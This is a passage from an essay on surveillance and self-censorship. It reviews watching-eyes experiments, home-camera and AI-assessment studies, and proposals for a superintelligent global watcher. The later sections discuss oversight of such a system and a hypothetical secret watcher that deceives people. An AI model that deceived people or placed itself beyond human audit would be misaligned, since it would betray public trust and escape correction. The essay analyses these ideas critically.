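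Carbon and Hesslinger (2011), in *Bateson et al.'s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, pointed out that the experiment had only ten data points, one for each week. The pictures also alternated in a fixed order, so anything else that happened every second week could have produced the same pattern. When they corrected the original test for unequal variation between the two conditions, the result just missed significance (p = 0.054), although one of their alternative tests still gave a significant result. Their own experiment with 138 students found no effect of eyes, but it asked what people would do in imagined situations, so it was not a close replication of the coffee-room experiment.

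A small experiment can find a large effect even when the true effect is slight. Weekly totals in Newcastle varied so much that payments in the eye weeks had to be roughly double those in the flower weeks to be statistically significant. If eyes raised payments by only 10 percent and 40 departments ran the same experiment, one or two would, by luck, see payments at least double, and a journal would readily publish that result. Most of the others would find no significant effect and might never write it up, so readers would conclude that eyes double what people pay.

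In his blog post *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) says that his own group has not held back any results. That is reassuring about his group, but selective reporting can also happen between groups, when only those that get exciting results by chance have something to report.

Stefanie Northover and three colleagues combined the experiments on generosity in two meta-analyses. Northover's summary for the psychology society SPSP describes 26 experiments on how much people gave and 27, with 19,512 participants, on whether they gave anything. Neither meta-analysis found a significant effect. *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that "Big Brother" eyes boost generosity* (Fradera, 2016) gives the effect sizes as 0.03 and 0.13 respectively. Northover was also suspicious of the conditions under which eyes were supposed to work. One study found an effect only when few people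 were around, and another only when many were.

Nettle objects that these meta-analyses left out the coffee-room study and others like it. In most of the experiments they included, people knew they were taking part in research, so the experimenter was already watching and a picture could add little. He expects pictures of eyes to affect people who don't know they are in an experiment, have few real onlookers and would otherwise seldom do the right thing. He knew of no attempt to repeat the coffee-room study directly.

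This is a reasonable defence, and it resembles the idea that Washington's police were already on camera. But it came after many null results, so it needs to be tested in new experiments that meet its conditions. At least one field experiment went against the theory, in the working paper *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers in the field*, by Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues.

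### Fewer people dropping litter

Pictures of eyes may be better at preventing bad behaviour than at encouraging generosity. Dear, Dutton and Fox argued in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior* (2019) that being seen to litter or cheat reliably damages a person's reputation, while being seen to give a lot does not reliably improve it. They reported that the pictures reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 percent across 15 experiments.

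That figure is a reduction in odds. If 40 percent of people would otherwise drop a leaflet, it would cut the share to 30 percent, a reduction of a quarter. The figure also depends on how the experiments are combined. When Dear and colleagues included all 15 and weighted them by precision, the reduction was only 12 percent, mainly because of a very large trial by the charity Keep Britain Tidy. In that trial, dog fouling fell by nearly half both where there were posters of eyes and in neighbouring areas without them. When they allowed for real differences between experiments, which gives small studies more weight, the reduction was again 35 percent.

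Some of their calculations are also hard to trust. They include p-values above 1, which are impossible. One test for publication bias should usually shrink an inflated estimate, but it gave an effect several times larger than the original. Dear and colleagues mention that real security cameras reduce crime by about 16 percent, and it would be strange if a photograph of eyes did twice as well. Some of the posters carried a police logo or the words "We're Watching You", which passers-by may have taken as a real warning.

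A later review of 91 articles, *How do eye cues affect behaviors* (2023), found a small but significant effect of 0.117 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile. The effect may not last, since Northover cites a finding that pictures of eyes increase generosity only when people see them briefly.

### Cameras in ten Finnish homes

A camera in the living room is harder to ignore than a poster. *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) describes the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, in which researchers installed video cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households. They also logged the use of computers, phones, televisions and shop loyalty cards. Twelve residents answered questions about stress every month and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

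The research institute's press release, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), reports that the system distressed or annoyed all but one of the participants. They particularly minded the cameras recording nudity, sex and their appearance, and they missed being able to be alone. The computer logging bothered them because it took away their anonymity.

Nearly all the residents changed their behaviour to control what the system recorded. Some hid activities from the cameras, and others moved them outside the home. One household gave up after six months. Among the rest, concern about privacy levelled off after about three months. The researchers attributed this to the changes in behaviour, which left less for the cameras to record.

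Twelve volunteers without a comparison group can't show how common such reactions would be. People who would have hated the cameras most presumably didn't volunteer, and the volunteers knew the watchers were researchers with no power to punish them. Both points suggest that compulsory government surveillance would disturb people more.

Even people who choose to install cameras can stop noticing them and then suddenly remember. In *Surveillance On/Off*, a study of people with home security systems, a 64-year-old woman describes sitting on the sofa with her family when they realised the camera was pointing at them. They could not tell whether it was recording.

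### What getting used to it means

Suppose a woman used to walk naked from the shower to her bedroom. After the cameras arrive she wears a bathrobe, and for the first few weeks she resents it. Six months later she tells an interviewer that she hardly thinks about the cameras any more. She may have gone back to walking around naked, or she may put on the bathrobe every morning without remembering why she started. Both count as habituation in everyday speech, but she has regained the freedom she lost only in the first case.

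A stress questionnaire can't distinguish these cases, because she would report equally little stress in both. The same problem affects the evidence that Americans lost interest in privacy within weeks of the Snowden disclosures. Some may have gone back to searching freely, while others may have stopped noticing what they no longer searched for. The example of the Finnish residents suggests that people may also carry on with the activity somewhere else.

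Researchers could tell the three apart by recording both what people do and how they feel, and by continuing to do so after the cameras are removed.

| What researchers would measure | The inhibition has faded | The restriction has become normal | The activity has moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort after six months | Low | Low | Low, if the other place is convenient |
| The activity at home, with cameras on | Back to its old level | Still reduced | Still reduced |
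| The activity outside the home | Unchanged | Unchanged | Increased |
| Response to a sudden reminder | May drop again | Little change | Little change at home |
| After the cameras are removed | No change | Stays reduced, at least for a while | Returns home quickly |

The main difficulty is finding out how people behaved before the cameras arrived, since researchers can't film a home to learn what its residents do when nobody is filming. They could ask residents to keep a private diary for a month before the cameras are installed, and to hand it over only when the study has ended. They could also fit the cameras with shutters and close them in randomly chosen weeks, so that residents could see that nothing was recording. If the woman wore her bathrobe only when the shutters were open, she would still be holding back in front of the cameras. If she also wore it when they were closed, the researchers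 would need her diary to tell whether the cameras had changed her habits or she had always dressed that way.

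## Being assessed or monitored by an AI

The Finnish volunteers knew that researchers might look at their recordings. Software can now assess recordings that no person ever watches. Some exam software does this, flagging movements that might indicate cheating. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) quotes a student who learned to keep unnaturally still: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." This is a chilling effect, because fidgeting is not cheating. Schauer's theory explains it well, since the student was afraid that the software would mistake an innocent movement for cheating.

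A student monitored by an AI during an exam might be more relaxed with a human invigilator, who can tell stretching from glancing at notes. But people also have reasons to prefer a machine, which won't gossip about them or think they're stupid.

### Guessing what an AI rewards

People who think an AI is assessing them present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of whom were applying for something or imagining that they were.

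In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictional college. Half were told that an AI would assess how they approached an unspecified task, and half that a person would. On a scale from 1 to 7, those expecting an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). The difference in analytical ratings was 0.44 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 67th percentile. In a representative American sample, the difference was 0.30 standard deviations, and it was larger among younger people.

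An imaginary application has no real consequences, so Goergen and colleagues also offered 1,789 people a real chance to join a research pool. Applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. The median was 16 for applicants who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. The difference is small, equal to moving one analytical attribute up past two intuitive ones.

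In another experiment, people who described themselves without any assessor averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. If the first figure is closest to the truth, people exaggerated how analytical they were for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI.

Goergen and colleagues calculated that 27 percent of participants would get a job requiring a score above 6 only if an AI assessed them. That figure probably overstates the effect, because people rarely give identical answers several days apart, and some would have moved across the threshold even with the same assessor. Answers did change more, however, when the assessor changed.

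Participants assumed that the AI preferred analytical people, though nothing in the instructions suggested it. The effect disappeared when Goergen and colleagues asked some applicants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. These applicants presented themselves as no more analytical than people with a human assessor. In another experiment, applicants who wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition presented themselves as more intuitive than people with a human assessor. They may have taken the instruction as a hint about how to get into the pool, but they would still have been conforming to a standard they had guessed.

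Unlike the people in Penney's theory of conformity, Goergen's applicants had nobody to copy, so they followed what they imagined the assessor preferred. These results suggest that people need only think they know the norm they are expected to meet, whereas Foucault's theory requires them to know it. An employer could therefore discourage intuitive answers without meaning to, even if its software rewards them.

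People who expected an AI assessor also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less concerned with ethical and social considerations than people who expected a human. These findings were exploratory, and someone who plays down her willingness to take risks in an application may take just as many at work. If people did take fewer risks at work, that would matter more than their becoming more analytical, because they would try fewer new things.

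### Known and unknown audiences

Psychologists had studied the same tendency with human audiences long before employers used AI. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people's judgments and choices change when they expect to have to justify them. People tend to shift towards an audience's views when they know what those views are, and to think more self-critically when they don't.

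Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on subjects such as capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers promised some of them confidentiality and told the others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown.

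People who knew their partner's views shifted their opinions towards those views. People who didn't know their partner's views thought in more complex ways if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. For example, they might weigh the need to deter murder against the danger of executing someone innocent. People who had already committed to a position mostly looked for reasons why they were right.

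In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps people think better only when they respect their audience, do not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Goergen's applicants treated an AI assessor as a known audience, even though few applicants know how one works. A stereotype about computers gave them a standard to aim for, so they had less reason to wonder what objections an assessor might raise. However, Goergen and colleagues measured how people presented themselves, not how well they reasoned, so they may have missed some self-criticism.

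Making people less sure of the standard may be enough to stop them from conforming to it. In a preliminary test, asking people to consider that they might be wrong about the algorithm closed only a little over half the gap between their beliefs about algorithms and their beliefs about human assessors. Yet in the main experiment, the same request removed the whole difference in self-presentation. This is only suggestive, because the two tests used different participants, but it is what one would expect from Tetlock's work.

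Goergen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to tell people about AI assessment and how it reaches decisions. Accurate information would correct false guesses, but it would also give applicants a real standard to imitate, which complicates the case for transparency.

### Fewer ideas for a theme park

Schlund and Zitek tested whether AI monitoring reduces the number of ideas people have. In one of their four experiments, 117 people at an American university worked in groups on video calls to think of themes for a theme park. Each call included an extra participant with no picture, labelled as either a research assistant or "AI Technology Feed". The AI was fictitious. After three minutes, every group received the same written message that they were not producing enough ideas. Each person then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park.

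People who thought an AI was monitoring them came up with 6.18 attractions on average, 20 percent fewer than the 7.74 for those who thought a person was monitoring them (uncertainty range about 3 to 37 percent). In an earlier version with 157 students, the averages were 6.07 and 8.37, but the research assistant delivered the message aloud and then left, while the AI stayed in the call throughout.

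Neither experiment included a group that worked without a monitor, so the AI may have suppressed ideas, or the research assistant may have spurred people to try harder. Schlund and Zitek also counted the ideas without judging their quality, and participants had only five minutes to get used to being monitored.

Schlund and Zitek expected people monitored by an AI to produce fewer ideas because they would feel less free and want to regain some control. People did report less autonomy under the AI (3.91 against 4.61 on a scale from 1 to 7), but those who felt less free did not produce fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that the AI may instead have made people uneasy or less able to concentrate.

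Students also complained more about the AI monitor. In the earlier version, 31 percent of those with the AI monitor criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 percent of those with a human monitor. One objected that the AI had interrupted when people were just trying to think. The research assistant also sent the message regardless of what each group was doing, but students may have been more willing to assume that a person had a reason for sending it.

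### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite preference. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with 3,499 participants and concluded that people accept tracking more readily when no human is involved. In the first, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a practice test, one using only an algorithm and the other also involving a human analyst. Both supposedly improved results equally, but 79 percent chose the algorithm-only version.

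In another experiment, 215 MBA students rated two job offers from companies that used badges to track employees' social interactions. They preferred the company where only an algorithm analysed the data, because they worried less about what people would think of them and expected to feel freer. But neither offer was attractive, with an average likelihood of accepting of 3.54 out of 7 for the algorithm and 2.66 for a human analyst.

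Schlund and Zitek thought the purpose of the monitoring might explain the conflict with their own results. They asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone while either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, people expected less autonomy under the algorithm than under the person. When it was to help them improve, the difference disappeared. Raveendhran and Fast had also varied the purpose when they asked 1,101 people to imagine wearing badges at work. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

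| Measure | Algorithm, for feedback | Person, for feedback | Algorithm, for evaluation or decisions | Person, for evaluation or decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | 3.18 | 3.03 | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Intention to quit (Schlund and Zitek) | 4.34 | 4.55 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Acceptance of tracking (Raveendhran and Fast) | 3.28 | 2.81 | 2.91 | 2.59 |

Both teams found that people minded monitoring less when it was for feedback. But Raveendhran and Fast's participants still preferred the algorithm when the company would use the data for personnel decisions, so the purpose of the monitoring doesn't fully explain why the two teams' results differ.

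People's reactions may also depend on what the monitor sees. Supervisors often listen to sales calls, and a person can hear that a customer was impossible to please. It is much stranger for someone in human resources to study a record of everyone a colleague talked to that day. People may fear that a person will judge them and that a machine will misjudge them, and the job determines which fear is stronger. A saleswoman who spends twenty minutes with a grieving customer might want a human to assess the call, because software could mark her as slow. If she cried afterwards, she would probably prefer that only the software knew.

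Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) also emphasise the loss of context. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, they draw on a three-wave survey of 435 European online workers to argue that this loss helps determine whether people comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it. A better test of the two fears would give the same data to an algorithm and a person, and vary how embarrassing the data were and how much context they needed.

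Whether people are monitored seems to matter more than who or what monitors them. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,063 people to imagine a job with or without tracking badges. Without badges, 82 percent liked the situation, compared with 47 percent when an algorithm analysed the badge data and about 41 percent when a person did. This drop is much larger than the slight fall in job satisfaction in the meta-analyses of workplace monitoring, perhaps because people who only imagine a badge have had no chance to get used to it.

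People may also accept monitoring by an algorithm and still behave less freely under it. Raveendhran and Fast mostly measured what people would agree to, and Stoycheff's experiment suggested that people who approve of surveillance can still censor themselves.

### Chats that other people can read

Many people confide in chatbots, perhaps partly because no human is listening. Raveendhran and Fast cite a study by Lucas and colleagues in which people in a clinical interview were more willing to disclose sensitive information when they believed the interviewer was automated. Chatbot users would probably confide less if they learned that other people could read what they type.

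People who share a chatbot subscription can usually see each other's conversations. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts, mostly for ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 users at length. The interviewees had good reason to feel watched, since 30 of the 36 admitted reading other people's chats. One had asked the chatbot whether their girlfriend was in the wrong in an argument, and she read the exchange and objected.

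Some users softened what they wrote, for instance by using more formal and polite language. Others asked what they wanted and then deleted the conversation, or opened a separate free account for private questions. One team leader deleted everything because some colleagues might think she did nothing but work, and others might think she didn't know something she should. The account's history doesn't show questions that users decided not to ask. One participant, for example, wanted a horoscope reading but was reluctant to enter personal details: "I think about asking, then stop myself."

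Being visible also had benefits. Users learned to write better prompts by reading other people's, and some left their conversations in place because they hoped others would find them useful. One user polished the English in practice conversations in case somebody looked, which may have improved that user's English.

Song and colleagues found their participants through personal contacts, social media and university communities, and did not compare them with people who had private accounts. The interviews therefore show how people hold back, but not how common this is or how many questions go unasked.

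Some interviewees preferred to share an account with strangers because they felt more self-conscious in front of friends. Raveendhran and Fast similarly found that people expected to be slightly more motivated at work when a stranger analysed their data than when a coworker did. An AI company employee who reviewed chats would also be a stranger, so users might feel less embarrassed than in front of a friend. But they would have other reasons to fear a reviewer who could close their account or contact the police. A person researching explosives for a novel might worry more about the reviewer than about a flatmate.

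Chatbot users may also change what they write because they expect an AI to learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. People made different decisions when they knew their choices would train an AI, and the change could become a habit. They may have been trying to teach the AI something, so fear of being watched may not explain the change.

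## Proposals for a superintelligence that watches for catastrophe

Several writers have proposed systems that would watch everyone on Earth, because they fear that technology will one day let a handful of people, or a single badly designed AI, kill billions. Nobody could avoid being watched the way a chat user can by opening another account or closing the program. The purest version is a backstop superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans that intervenes only to prevent catastrophe and otherwise leaves people to govern themselves. None of the proposals below fits that description exactly.

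### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. In his main example, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

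Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual, nothing can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very diverse motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

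In the world of easy nuclear weapons, keeping the discovery secret would only delay the danger, because other physicists would make it too. Governments could not confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Threats of punishment would stop most people, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Punishing them afterwards would not bring back the cities, so states would have to notice the preparations and intervene. A country that refused to watch its citizens because it valued privacy would endanger all the others, so the surveillance would have to be worldwide.

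*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. How much this matters depends on the weapon. If one person in a billion were willing, there would be about eight such people in the world. If each destroyed a city, the result would be horrific but would not end civilisation. But if they could start pandemics that killed billions, any one of them could cause a global catastrophe.

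In a thought experiment called the "High-tech Panopticon", Bostrom describes what such policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the sound and video in real time, using cues such as hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" reviews the feed and can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People can take the tag off only where other sensors can replace it, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

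Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, and he does not recommend building the system. He says he offers no verdict on the overall balance of arguments, and he lists despotism and bland conformity among the possible harms. His argument supports only a narrow mandate to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Yet he suggests that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. To do that, it would have to go beyond the narrow mandate and report crimes such as burglary as well as bomb-making.

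### A nanny for two hundred years

Bostrom's tags need AI that can recognise suspicious behaviour, but people still decide what to do about it. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel imagined giving those decisions to an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and off, and control a huge number of robots. Its main job would be to delay the Singularity, the upheaval he expected from vastly more intelligent AI, until people had worked out how to make it go well. After at most 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

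Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets people do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that humans are losing the ability to keep track of it. He disliked his own proposal, writing "I hate bosses and bureaucracies", but he thought the nanny, like government, might be an unpleasant necessity. The abstract of his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also mentions a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

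The nanny's mandate is much wider than a backstop's. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its goals. A rival AI would clearly count, and an encryption method that blocked its surveillance might too. Goertzel does not describe any penalties, but he compares the nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees, who would presumably take away any dangerous tools.

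He also includes no rule about what the nanny must tell people. It would be very reluctant to do anything that most people would object to "if they knew about the action in advance", which suggests that they often would not know. A nanny could meet this condition by predicting what people would think, without asking them.

According to *Nanny AI*, an online entry on the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. The objection is serious because Goertzel's case depends on the nanny being much easier to build. His nanny would not rapidly rewrite itself, which avoids the problem of keeping its goals intact through many rewrites. But its builders would still have to specify those goals correctly, and Goertzel admits he has no perfect solution. He answers only "Oops" when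 he imagines a critic asking what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw just after the nanny took charge.

### An operating system for the Solar System

Ten years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had described a watcher that needed no officers or robots. He called it the Sysop, short for system operator. It would be a superintelligence that ran all the matter in the Solar System as an operating system runs a computer. It would do whatever people asked, including making them superintelligent, unless the request broke the rules. Nobody could kill anyone else, use more than their share of resources or upgrade another person's mind without consent.

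The Sysop would also stop people from using a home computer to create and torment an AI that could suffer. Yudkowsky hoped that the Sysop's presence would be "utterly unobtrusive", but to enforce this rule it would have to know what every computer was running.

He thought the alternative was a future with many independent superintelligences, each ruling its own territory. If defence was stronger than attack, nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a territory whose ruler tortured them. If new superintelligences kept appearing, one would sooner or later be an aggressor and swallow up everyone who was not behind perfect defences. If each has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the chance that a hundred of them include at least one aggressor is 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). A single Sysop would run the 1 percent risk only once, but if it turned out badly, nobody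 would be left to oppose it.

Anyone who tried to break the rules would fail. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a man who hates interference can do as he likes with his own property, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, he gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky thought this picture was childishly human, but he used it to argue that a watcher can be all-powerful without meddling.

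In a mailing-list discussion titled *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the Sysop as a prediction about what a friendly superintelligence would choose rather than a goal in itself, and he expected such an AI to drop the idea if it proved unnecessary. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) revised his account of what a friendly AI should aim at. By December 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictured a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and vanish once nobody needed it. But he thought programmers had no right to build in this preference, and that the AI should instead work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The economist Robin Hanson replied that many people would not be grateful for such an AI and would regard the attempt to build it as an act of war.

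Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) contrasts this with a talk from about 2001 in which he proposed the Sysop to an audience of five.

The table compares the three proposals.

| Question | High-tech Panopticon | AI Nanny | Sysop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it observe? | Sound and video around every person | The online and physical world, through existing and future surveillance systems | In effect, everything in the Solar System |
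| What does it forbid? | Preparing mass destruction, and perhaps ordinary crimes | Technologies that threaten its goals | Killing, coercion, and taking more than one's share |
| What happens on a breach? | Warnings, then police or a drone, then possible arrest | It stops the project, by means Goertzel leaves open | The action fails |
| What do people know? | Everyone wears a tag and knows why | No stated rule | No stated rule, but a blocked person might get an error message |

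### Why human watchers are no longer the limit

Bentham's inspector could not look into every cell at once, and the Stasi knew only what its informers happened to hear. Watching all the footage from Washington's police cameras would have taken dozens of full-time staff. If one person watched each freedom tag live, in eight-hour shifts, a world of eight billion people would need 24 billion watchers.

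Software that views the footage first removes this limit. Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a target rather than an estimate of the tags' cost. But he thought it plausible that a state making full use of 2019 technology could already guard against a considerable share of the threats from individuals. Encryption would not protect anyone from the tags, because their cameras could see what people typed.

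The human reviewers could still become a bottleneck. Suppose the AI raises one false alarm per person per year, and an officer needs five minutes to dismiss it. Dismissing them all would take 667 million hours a year, or more than 330,000 full-time officers. With one false alarm per person per day, it would take over 120 million officers. A superintelligence that settled the alarms itself would solve the staffing problem, but no human would check its decisions.

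Mistakes about who is dangerous are harder to fix with more staff. If 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are would-be attackers and a test wrongly picks out one innocent person in a thousand, it will accuse about eight million innocent people, a thousand for every attacker. Bostrom predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter if there was no universal monitoring. To keep to that ratio, a test that caught every plotter could wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

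Watching what people do should produce fewer errors than guessing what they might do, but how many fewer depends on the weapon. Bostrom says it matters how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. Growing a dangerous virus might take weeks and unusual equipment. A bomb made from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would be harder to recognise, because someone holding those materials could be mending a lamp.

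### Protecting people from the watcher

Bostrom's tags automatically blur intimate parts of the body, and the system can hide faces and names until investigators need them. This would spare people some embarrassment in front of the officers. But investigators can restore a name only if the system has kept it, and Bostrom's description sets no date for deleting anything. Solove's worries about what later owners do with old records would therefore apply to a lifetime of video.

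In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could replace some of the officers. The system would send an anonymous clip to 100 random people and pass it to the authorities if at least 10 found it suspicious. If viewers judge independently and each has a 5 percent chance of misreading an innocent act as suspicious, the clip goes forward about 3 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance, it goes forward more than half the time. The scheme would protect people whose habits nearly everyone recognises, but not someone whose religious ritual or hobby looks sinister to a tenth of the population.

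Bostrom's most promising idea is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information she needed. He thinks cryptography and machine learning might make this possible, though he leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

Bostrom also considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a discovery might give only hours or days of warning, while the system would take years to build. He quotes an objection from Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Even if officials respected the law for years, the cameras would remain for anyone who later wanted to misuse them. Bostrom accepts this risk, but argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis.

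The people who build or run a watcher need watching too. In the High-tech Panopticon, both AI and humans monitor the freedom officers. *Liberty by Design* proposes that legislatures and courts use their own AI, because otherwise an executive branch with a superintelligence would be too strong for them. Goertzel favoured open, international and democratic development of the nanny. He also argued that its developers would not dare to add a secret password, since anyone who suspected them might torture them to get it. But suspicion alone would put them in that danger, whether or not they had added a password.

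Humans can check other humans, or software whose output they understand, but how they could check a superintelligence is much less clear. Goertzel's comparison shows the problem, since chimpanzees cannot audit their keeper. For this reason, Yudkowsky did not rely on outside checks. He thought that once an AI stopped wanting to be friendly, people had already lost, so its builders had to get its motives right.

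### Should people know about the watcher?

Designers who wanted people to behave as if nobody was watching might want to keep the watcher secret. People who didn't suspect that it existed would not have it on their minds. A secret watcher would not deter anyone, but this would matter little with people whom no threat can deter, because the watcher would only have to stop them.

Yudkowsky considered a similar deception in *Free to Optimize*, an essay from January 2009. He worried that people would stop using their own strength if they believed a powerful AI would always rescue them. The AI could pretend it would not help, then help anyway when things went wrong. He thought a superintelligence might get away with this, but objected that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. Someone who thinks she lives in a self-governing society has much the same reason to object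 to a secret guardian, even one that never interferes with her.

A secret watcher would also have to act without leaving evidence. If laboratories kept having accidents whenever they approached a certain discovery, someone might eventually notice. Learning that something had been controlling events for decades would shock people far more than the Snowden disclosures, which revealed that an agency collected data. Nobody would then have reason to believe the watcher's assurances about anything else.

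An open watcher avoids the deception, but its design still affects how aware of it people are. A tag around the neck would remind its wearer of the system every time she got dressed. Glasses, which Bostrom mentions as an alternative, would be easier to forget, and sensors in walls easier still. The Sysop would be the least noticeable, since a person could learn about it at school and never encounter it unless she tried something forbidden.

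Yudkowsky preferred a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for people to plan around, to one with a meddling guardian. He pointed out that nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because people understand how gravity works and know it has no exceptions. If a watcher's rules were equally clear, people would know exactly what they were free to do.

A watcher for catastrophes could not always make its rules that clear. In Bostrom's imaginary 1930s, a public ban on running a current through metal between two sheets of glass would show everyone how to make a bomb. The authorities would have to forbid something much broader, such as all unlicensed experiments with electricity, or refuse to explain what they were looking for. Bostrom expects that physicists shut out of their own field would spend their time guessing at the reason, and that some would guess correctly. A Sysop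 could leave the rule unwritten and block only the fatal arrangement of parts. The experimenter would still learn from the error message that he had found something dangerous, but he could not use it.

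## What people would stop attempting under such a watcher

No study has observed people living under a superintelligence, so any prediction of what they would stop attempting has to rely on evidence about weaker watchers, such as employers, police forces and research funders. These watchers miss much of what people do, and they care about far more than preventing catastrophe. *Development and validation of the Chilling Effects in Media Scale* (2026) found that the chilling effects of corporate and government surveillance overlap only partly, so an AI watcher might have effects that nobody has measured yet.

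A mathematical model can at least show what perfect surveillance would do to people who weigh risks.

### A model of dissent and self-censorship

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) describes an authority that watches a population and punishes dissent. Dissent can be anything the authority dislikes, from criticising the government to breaking a speed limit. Each person has a level of desired dissent, from 0 to 1, which is how far she would go if nobody could punish her. Her boldness measures how much she cares about acting as she wants compared with avoiding punishment.

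The authority has three settings. Tolerance is the level of dissent up to which it punishes nobody, and severity is the size of the punishment beyond that. Surveillance, from 0 to 1, is the chance that it notices even the mildest act. More extreme acts are easier to notice:

chance of noticing = surveillance + (1 − surveillance) × actual dissent

Each person then chooses the act that gives her the highest value of

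boldness × (1 − desired dissent + actual dissent) − expected punishment

People behave in one of three ways. Compliant people want to do no more than the authority tolerates, so they do as they like. Self-censoring people want to do more than that but hold back. Defiant people do what they want and risk punishment.

If surveillance is imperfect and the punishment grows with the offence, people who want to dissent moderately may defy the authority, while those who want to dissent in extreme ways hold back. Suppose a woman wants to dissent at a level of 0.6 and has a boldness of 2, and the authority tolerates dissent up to 0.2 and punishes with a severity of 4. With surveillance at 0, she dissents at 0.35. With surveillance at 0.25, she dissents at only 0.27, and at 0.5 she stays within the permitted 0.2.

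Under perfect surveillance, with punishment that grows with the offence, a person who wants to dissent more than the authority tolerates will defy it if her boldness is at least as great as the severity of the punishment. Otherwise she will censor herself fully. How much more she wants to dissent makes no difference.

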